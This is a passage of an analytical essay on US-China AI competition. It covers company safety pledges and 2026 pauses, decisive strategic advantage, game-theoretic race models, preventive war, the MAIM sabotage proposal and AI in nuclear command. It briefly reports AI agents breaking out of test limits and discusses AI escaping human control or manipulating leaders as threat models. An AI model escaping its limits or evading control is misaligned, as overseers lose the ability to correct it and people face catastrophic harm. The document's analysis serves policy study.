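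Two accidents chosen because they happened during rivalries cannot show how often rivalry causes accidents. Schedule pressure also contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when NASA faced no comparable race. The two accidents do show how haste leads people to accept known problems. In both cases, people recovered and corrected their mistakes, which might be impossible after a loss of control over AI.

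### Pledges and pauses in 2025 and 2026

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer is fully cautious only if its lead is large enough.

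OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Its 2018 charter had made a much stronger commitment in the other direction, promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. That would have reduced enmity, as the Armstrong model uses the term, to almost nothing, but OpenAI has continued to compete.

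Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already use the same reasoning when they cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In November 2025 Trump demanded one federal standard in place of differing state laws, and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. A single standard could be strict, so this demand is weaker evidence than an outright refusal to regulate would be. But by September 2026 he was saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

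The same summer also brought the clearest evidence that rivals can sometimes stop. After AI agents broke out of the limits set for their tests, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved a release planned for October, according to Reuters.

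Leading figures in AI have asked for a slower race. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking Washington to support international work on the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

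These pauses refute the strongest version of the argument, in which competition makes restraint impossible, but they fit a milder version in which it makes restraint harder. The companies stopped only after failures, for weeks rather than months, and decided themselves when to resume. Investigations and bad publicity also gave them selfish reasons to stop. A company's decision to pause after its own system misbehaves doesn't show that it would pause for a danger nobody has seen yet.

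In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve, so Anthropic has some reason to doubt the value of stopping alone. But a reduction of 18 percentage points would still be very large.

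### Companies or governments?

Most of these models describe companies, and the leading American companies' nearest rivals are one another. If the rivalry with China ended, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers and investors. One could conclude that commercial competition is what makes AI development less safe and that great-power rivalry is a pretext.

This objection is right about the daily pressure. The Armstrong formula supports it, because a smaller lead allows less safety. But the formula also includes enmity, which is probably higher between governments than between companies whose staff often move from one to another.

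Rivalry between states matters mainly because it weakens government, the one body that could hold all the companies to a common rule. A government can normally require competing firms to meet the same safety standard, as it does for aircraft and medicines, so no firm loses ground to the others by complying. Officials are less likely to impose such a standard if they fear it would give China the lead. The White House accord of September 2026, for instance, is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development.

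It is uncertain how much the fear of China explains the lack of strict AI regulation in the United States. American governments have been reluctant to regulate technology companies for decades, and the companies would lobby against strict rules even without the rivalry. The rivalry makes regulation harder to pass, but California and New York both passed safety laws for frontier AI in 2025 despite warnings about China.

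### Do buyers want reliable systems?

A more optimistic objection is that competition itself rewards safety. Banks do not want software that invents figures, and generals do not want drones that attack their own side. If unreliable AI loses customers and battles, careful developers should outcompete careless ones.

Competition improves the qualities buyers can observe. Companies advertise lower error rates, and an AI agent that deletes a customer's files soon gets a bad reputation. But buyers have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, and they cannot easily test for behaviour that appears only in rare situations or in more powerful versions. A model might perform millions of ordinary tasks reliably and still act against its developers' intentions once it had the chance to escape their control.

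Armed forces have accepted great risks even when the harm fell on their own people. Stafford and colleagues cite the rapid modernisation of American military aircraft during the Second World War, when flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The air force wanted reliable aircraft, but it also wanted them quickly. In a version of the paper's model where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, competition still pushes states to take more risk than they otherwise would. The wish for reliable systems therefore only limits the danger, and it works best where failures are frequent, visible and harmful to the buyer. A loss of control over AI might happen without any earlier failures for the buyer to learn from.

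## Decisive advantage and the case for getting there first

Many people who accept that a hurried race would be dangerous still want their own country to win it. They believe the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, so coming second would also be a disaster.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a level of technology and other strengths that would let a state or company achieve "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats this advantage as the finishing line that makes competition over AI a race. If the winner lacked it, the losers could resist together and might eventually catch up.

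A decisive strategic advantage is much more than a lead, and also more than a monopoly or hegemony.

| Term | What its holder has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Better technology than its rivals, for now | American AI models in 2026 |
| Monopoly | Something nobody else has | The American atomic bomb, 1945–49 |
| Hegemony | Enough power to set most of the rules, though others can refuse to follow | The United States after the Soviet collapse of 1991 |
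| Decisive strategic advantage | Enough power to dominate all rivals lastingly | None so far |

### What the nuclear monopoly did not achieve

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet test of August 1949, but it could not dominate the Soviet Union. In 1946 Washington offered to give up its bombs to an international authority once inspections were in place, and Moscow refused. Soviet-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

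The monopoly had some value, since it reassured western Europe while American soldiers were going home. But the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of western Europe, and Truman did not want another world war.

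*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give a state a decisive military advantage. The leap in military power must be extremely fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. It must also stop nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating. Superintelligence would therefore have to provide a much larger advantage than the atomic bomb gave Truman, because China and Russia now have nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none until 1949.

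Superintelligence could be more decisive than the atomic bomb in one respect, because an AI system might design its own successor and speed up weapons research as well. If a country nine months ahead began to make progress at ten times the normal rate, its lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress. For this advantage to be decisive, the country would also have to keep its monopoly, which it could lose if the model's weights were stolen.

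### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow within a few years. He argued that if companies can build superintelligence, somebody will, even if the United States holds back, and that the Chinese government will not ignore such an important technology for long.

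Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Once AI can do most kinds of work, a country can run millions of copies as researchers and engineers. Faster research strengthens the economy and the armed forces, and it also produces better AI, which speeds up research further. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated a large Iraqi army in weeks.

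Aschenbrenner feared that an authoritarian government would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which called for a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI. People who live in democracies have an obvious reason to prefer that outcome. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the moral claim that democracies should hold such power from a claim about national self-interest. No government wants a rival to dominate it, so any argument from self-interest that works for Washington also works for Beijing.

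Supporters of racing also say a lead makes AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

There is also a technical argument for speed. Researchers need powerful models to find out how powerful models misbehave, and those models may be able to do some of the alignment research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow the work of making it safe. And if aligned AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, each year of delay would lead to deaths it could have prevented.

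In November 2024, the US-China Commission proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The plan included long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they needed.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, makes a more unusual argument for speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. However, governments that think they are in a race usually become more secretive, so the race may not be as open as her argument requires.

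### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even a country with swarms of AI-controlled drones and enormous wealth could not safely invade it.

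Fearon considers several ways in which AGI might remove that protection:

- It might hack into the systems that control a rival's nuclear weapons. The rival could disconnect them from all outside networks.
- It might help to destroy all of a rival's weapons in a surprise attack. An enormous number of things would have to go right the first time, and nobody could test the plan under real conditions.
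- It might make a missile shield that works. The rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

He adds that intelligence cannot overcome every limit. If a general chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence cannot predict the choice.

Fearon's argument about weapons is convincing for the near future, because a rival needs only a few surviving bombs to make an attack unbearable. He is less sure about an AGI that manipulates people, and admits he does not know what could be done if one brainwashed or blackmailed a country's leaders.

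He also doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence, since it is supposed to be something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real danger.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument doesn't directly apply to them. A state with superintelligence might be able to dominate nearly all of them while China, Russia and a few others stayed independent. That would be an extreme form of hegemony, but not a decisive strategic advantage. The prospect of it would still give every government a strong reason not to fall far behind, but a weaker reason to risk extinction to finish first than the prospect of a decisive advantage would.

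### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumption behind the race, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and argue that this is why a race would be self-defeating. A country would have to get past three dangers to win.

The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its independence may attack before the project is finished. A racing state can escape this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win themselves. But the case for racing depends on governments understanding the stakes. A project of this size would also be very hard to hide, and if the rivals have a real chance of winning, the racing state's own victory is far from certain.

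The second danger is loss of control. An AI system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it. Its abilities would have to grow quickly to be decisive, because otherwise other countries could keep up, and that speed would leave its developers very little time to notice and correct a mistake. The third danger is that the people who controlled such a system could also seize power at home.

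This argument is powerful against anyone who is certain that superintelligence will be decisive, but weaker against a government that sees only a small chance of a decisive advantage and wants to stay close to the frontier just in case. The danger of war, unlike the danger of losing control, also depends on what leaders believe, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that many would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

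Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider more routes to catastrophe than misaligned AI, preventive war and the misuse of AI to seize power. They add a series of shocks that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines until people can't take them back. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to answer the others. Even if each of the five had only an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Several could also occur long after the first AGI, so winning the race would not bring safety.

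They accept that racing may be warranted if the other side is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and point out that each country's behaviour affects the other's. The evidence that Beijing is racing is weak, which supports the first of these objections.

### Spending a lead on safety

In 2026, Amodei still supported part of the case for racing, but not racing at full speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, he argued that democracies should deny chips to authoritarian states. This would slow those states down, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully and still get there first. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down.

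This plan needs a long enough lead. In Gan's illustrative model, the common rule added 51 months to the dangerous period, and the American lead would cover less than a fifth of that delay. A longer lead would depend on chip controls working much better or on China slowing down too.

The leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report in *Fortune* that the company never kept the promise. But the pauses of 2026 show that companies can sometimes give up weeks of progress.

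One objection to Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength is that Washington tried this in 1946, when it had the bomb and Moscow did not. Rendall and colleagues add that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without being attacked, then intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that an American government would want a safety regime. The Trump administration speaks of "global AI dominance" but has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

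### A worked example: race or hold back?

Economists and political scientists have tried to model this dispute as solvable games. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, its gain from adopting the technology later.

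A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Let *A* be 10 and *B* be 2. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, it always finishes first. An AGI built at the accelerated pace causes each country an expected loss *C* of 3. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
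|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps to the baseline** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **United States accelerates** | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

The United States does better by accelerating whatever China does. It receives 7 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 3 instead of −1 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and receive 3, although each would have received 6 if both had held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

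If *C* rises from 3 to 5, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 5, so holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back. But a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets −3, compared with 1 if it also accelerates. Both countries will therefore hold back if they trust each other and race if they don't. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better. The result changes when *C* exceeds (*A* − *B*)/2, which is 4 here. A smaller prize for the winner or a larger share for the loser would have the same effect as a greater danger.

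Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first, though countries may still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

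In this example, a country whose rival is accelerating does better by accelerating too, however high *C* is, because the loss cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies the same reasoning to the timing of deployment, where the loss also cancels out.

Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the damage that a catastrophe does to each side, and *π* the probability that the AI is safe. If the loser gets nothing, the two payoffs are:

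- first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Deploying first is better than coming second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, regardless of the damage *D*. But deploying is worth doing for its own sake only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Suppose that deployment costs 1 unit, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe does 20 units of damage to each side. A developer with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 6.25, but one with a rival would deploy for anything above 1.25. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the damage doubles to 40, the upper limit rises to 11.25 and the lower one stays the same, so the region grows.

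This gets worse when a developer believes it is safer than its rival. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. A developer that really is safer would reduce the danger by going first, but both sides can believe they are the safer one. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified their companies in similar terms.

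Sharing the prize would help. With the original numbers, guaranteeing the loser 44% of it would delay deployment until the benefits to both sides exceeded the damage to both. Governments that distrust each other would find it hard to make such a promise credible.

The model assumes that the rival will deploy if the first developer waits, so it is not evidence that China would. It also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 count against that prediction, though they were short.

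The result in the earlier table also depends on the assumption that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. Suppose instead that the expected loss is 5 if one country accelerates but 10 if both do, because two hurried projects are more dangerous than one. Two accelerating countries would then get −4 each, while a country that held back against an accelerating rival would get −3. Holding back would be the better choice whatever the other country did. The argument for racing against a determined rival therefore depends on how much danger a country adds by racing too.

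### Could self-interest favour a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build that idea into a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and make its AI safe. A state that pauses may still finish first, in which case there is no catastrophe.

Let *C* be the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Let *r* be the risk from racing, *q* the chance that the rival wins when both choose the same policy, and *W* the share of the prize that the loser misses. The parameter *σ* measures how uncertain the outcome is, and *b* = *r*/*σ* is the boost in speed from racing.

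- A state prefers to pause when its rival pauses if *C* > *Wq*(1 − e^(−*b*))/*r* − 1.
- It prefers to pause even when its rival races if *C* > (1 − *r*)*Wq*(e^*b* − 1)/*r* − 1.

For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
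| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| As in the top row, but racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Most people would say human extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. On that view, a mutual pause is in each state's interest even if the winner takes everything, as long as each trusts the other to keep to it. The threshold for pausing alone is much higher. The result also depends on the size of the risk, as the bottom row shows using a 5% risk, which is closer to the survey medians.

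The model also applies to Amodei's plan. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides choose the same policy, with the other assumptions as in the top row. The leader will pause on its own if *C* is above about 1.4, but the laggard will pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. Between those values only the leader pauses, which lowers its chance of winning to 62% and the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. A large lead can therefore make it sensible to slow down alone, but it also gives a desperate rival more reason to race.

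The model's term "moratorium" is misleading. When both states pause, one of them still wins and benefits from a safe superintelligence, so the model describes careful development better than a ban. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, and cite Biden's 2023 executive order and the creation of AI safety institutes. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so concern among experts and voters has not consistently led to policy.

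A government that cannot tell which model fits has another option. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If those defences worked, a rival that reached AGI first would find it harder to use its lead to dominate, and the United States would have less to fear from coming second.

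## The argument that rivalry over AI could lead to war

Rivalry over AI could lead the United States and China into war in three ways. One government might start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. The two might misjudge each other's strength and enter a war that neither would have chosen with better information. Or machines that make or recommend military decisions might turn a small clash into a large war before people could intervene.

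A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. Better intelligence about a rival's AI, for example, reduces miscalculation but could also convince a government that it has to attack soon.

### How often arms races end in war

The arms race in military AI adds to these fears, because political scientists have long suspected that arms races cause wars. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 disputes between states. He built an index by multiplying the rates at which the two sides were expanding their armed forces, so it was high only if both were expanding quickly. Disputes that followed such an arms race usually ended in war, and the others almost never did.

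Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) found serious faults in Wallace's work. Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which supplied most of his wars. His index could also mistake a one-sided build-up for a race. When Diehl counted the disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970 again, most of the difference disappeared. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then tried several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. She found a link every time, even after removing the contested pairs from the world wars, but it was much weaker than Wallace's.

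| Count | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several counts | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

All three counts start from disputes, so they miss any arms race that stopped a dispute from breaking out. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore identified arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races were associated with more disputes and wars, and found no sign that they deterred anyone. A newer, similar count covers 2,324 confrontations between rivals. War followed 21% of those that came after a mutual build-up and 8% of the rest, though the measure of build-ups is still provisional.

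A correlation can't show that the weapons caused the wars. States that fear and hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight, so hostility could explain the whole pattern. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for tests that could distinguish a direct effect from an indirect or spurious one. Gibler and colleagues tried to make this distinction statistically, but hostility is hard to measure.

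Excluding Wallace's figures, disputes that follow an arms race become wars two or three times as often as other disputes, but about three-quarters of them still end without war. Most of the cases predate nuclear weapons, and none involves a technology that private companies develop mainly for civilian customers. The record justifies some concern about military AI but is a poor basis for estimating how large the danger is.

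### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so rivals should normally be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes cannot. A state that is growing stronger cannot make a believable promise not to use its strength later, which political scientists call the commitment problem. Fearon himself doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence.

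Suppose two states dispute benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The winner of a war takes everything that remains, and each side loses 15 by fighting. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, but only a 20% chance from the second year on.

- Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to the declining state.
- Fighting in the second year would be worth 0.2 × 90 − 15 = 3, so from then on its rival need offer it only 3.
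- The most the rival can concede in the first year is the whole 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 13.

The declining state attacks even though both states would do better by agreeing to a 60–40 split over the ten years. The split would give the declining state 60 instead of 45, and its rival 40 instead of the 25 that the rival can expect from war. The rival would gladly promise this today, but the declining state knows that after a year the rival could take nearly everything.

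Fearon's own version of the model has no final period. Let *p*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning now and *p*₂ its chance later. Let *c* be the declining state's cost of war, and let *δ*, between 0 and 1, measure how much that state values the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks if *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)². A large and sudden shift in power is enough to cause war, even if neither state is aggressive.

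The risk of war depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 60% to 56% in the second year, its rival could avert war by conceding the first year's benefits, and could make further concessions as the balance changed. An explosive improvement in AI would therefore be more dangerous than the slow spread that Ding expects.

In 1914 some German generals wanted war soon because they expected Russia's rearmament to make Germany's position hopeless by about 1917. Historians still disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War. In the AI version of this scenario, the United States is close to building superintelligence, and China expects to lose its independence as a result. An American president could promise not to use superintelligence against China, but China could not make that president or later ones keep the promise.

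Katzke and Futerman think China might then attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They add that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation.

### Reasons to doubt a preventive attack

Even a small risk of nuclear escalation can make attacking a worse choice for the declining state than accepting a near-certain decline. Suppose that a nuclear exchange would mean a loss of 1,000 for that state on the scale of the example. A 4% chance of one adds 40 to the expected losses from war, so attacking is worth only 5. Peace is worth 10, even if the rival takes everything after the first year.

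Leaders also have to believe that the decline is coming. If power didn't shift, the two states could settle on the 60–40 split. The declining state therefore gains from attacking only if it thinks the chance of the shift is above about 32%. Few governments have shown that much confidence that superintelligence will cause such a shift.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China might not want to stop American research. It could let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

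Attacks on AI may also achieve little. Developers can copy a model's weights to other sites and buy new chips. Some parts, such as large electrical transformers, can take two years or more to replace. But China would have to delay the American companies by more than six to nine months just to eliminate their lead in models.

The history of nuclear weapons offers a partial test of this argument. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. Iraq responded to the 1981 attack by expanding its programme in secret. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, but neither government attacked. These cases suggest that governments seriously consider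 preventive attacks, but that fear of a wider war usually restrains them when the target is a great power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, and that sabotage is easy enough for the powers to stop such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", and say that the great powers are already in this situation.

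The main trigger for this sabotage would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly spoil training runs through hackers or insiders, and after that openly attack power supplies and cooling systems. Bombing the data centres would be one of the most severe steps. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

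MAIM can keep the peace only under demanding conditions. Each state must be able to see when a rival is approaching the forbidden point and slow the rival's project in time. The state whose project is sabotaged must accept the damage without going to war. Both states must also have roughly the same idea of what would provoke an attack.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt these conditions in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether the software inside has begun to improve itself, and nobody knows how much delay sabotage would cause. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence research, objects that recursion is too vague a trigger and comes too late. He wants earlier red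 lines, so that rivals have time to notice when someone crosses one.

RAND's critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), questions the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike a rival that has not attacked anyone, at a moment of great uncertainty. That gives leaders a reason to start a conflict as well as a reason to avoid one.

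Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that intelligence agencies can monitor a project by reading its staff's messages and recruiting insiders, and that nuclear deterrence has also worked without exact red lines. In their view, MAIM would support a treaty, because treaties also need a means of enforcement.

The reply on spying is fairly strong, since the companies' security is weak against states. Mueller's analysis of defences also supports the claim that sabotage is easy. Data centres, power lines, software and researchers all need protection, and guarding most of them achieves little if an attacker can choose the weakest target. MAIM is less convincing on why rivals would stop at sabotage. Cheap, secret attacks are hard to trace, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong state or treat an ordinary fault as an attack.

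Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes a safer version of MAIM in the same RAND volume as Mueller. He would use trade penalties first and reserve military threats for extreme cases in which a state had broken clear, published safety standards. A government would then know what it had to do to avoid an attack, instead of having to guess as it would under MAIM without such standards.

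### Miscalculation and Kreps's case for speed

Fearon's 1995 article also explains how two rational governments can fight because each knows things the other doesn't. Each has reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so neither believes the other's warnings. In October 1950 General Douglas MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of China entering the Korean War. Beijing had warned through India's ambassador that it would intervene, but American officials thought it was bluffing. Chinese troops began crossing the border within days of MacArthur's assurance.

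AI could make such mistakes more common because it is hard to measure. Cyberweapons are a particular problem, since a state that proves it has broken into a rival's networks gives the rival a chance to shut it out. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its forces. Fearon takes almost the opposite view in his 2025 chapter, arguing that commanders who suspect their own systems might fail without warning would be less confident about starting any complex operation, which could make war slightly less likely.

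Sarah Kreps also cites uncertainty about rivals' AI, as her reason for wanting a faster and more open race to AGI. She compares the years before AGI with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. It could estimate how sanctions would damage an economy, how a blockade would affect politics at home, or how a rival would read a military exercise. Rival governments could run separate systems with common test scenarios and formats, then compare the forecasts. If the forecasts were similar, each government would have a better idea of what the other expected.

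Her argument depends on rivals being able to observe each other's progress through published test results, compute use and data centres' electricity consumption. She admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it. She also accepts that AI could confidently make false statements and that leaders might believe them.

The comparison with the early Cold War supports openness more than speed. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders, and satellites gave each a better view of the other's missiles. Their relations improved, but not because they developed weapons faster. Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so her argument involves a much longer period of uncertainty than many AI developers now expect.

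Her remedy also does not solve the commitment problem. In the numerical example, both states have complete information, and the declining one attacks because it knows what will happen. If Chinese leaders learned for certain that the United States was a year from superintelligence, they would be more likely to consider an attack, even though they would be less likely to misjudge the balance of power.

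### Finding submarines and missile launchers

Nuclear deterrence requires that a state can strike back after a surprise attack. Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers provide this ability because they are hard to find. AI can search far more satellite images and sonar recordings than people can, and it can combine faint signals from many sensors.

An attacker would need almost perfect results, because a single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. If a state has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 95% per weapon, it is about 0.6%.

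Fearon cites work by Edward Geist of RAND which argues that combining all the sensor data may be too complex for any computer. A defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Fearon also reports one suggestion that, if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to large lakes where enemy hunters couldn't follow, such as Lake Superior in North America, Lake Baikal in Russia and Qinghai Lake in China.

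Improvements far short of this could still be dangerous. China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile, so it has less room for losses. If Chinese commanders feared that AI had made their launchers easier to find, they could build more weapons or prepare to launch as soon as their sensors indicated an attack. Launching on warning protects the missiles but leaves commanders only minutes to discover that a warning is false.

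Fearon worries less about a planned first strike than about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. A state that believed AI had exposed its weapons could then use them too soon, even if it was mistaken.

### Machines in the chain of command

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. A machine that followed the warning might have advised retaliation.

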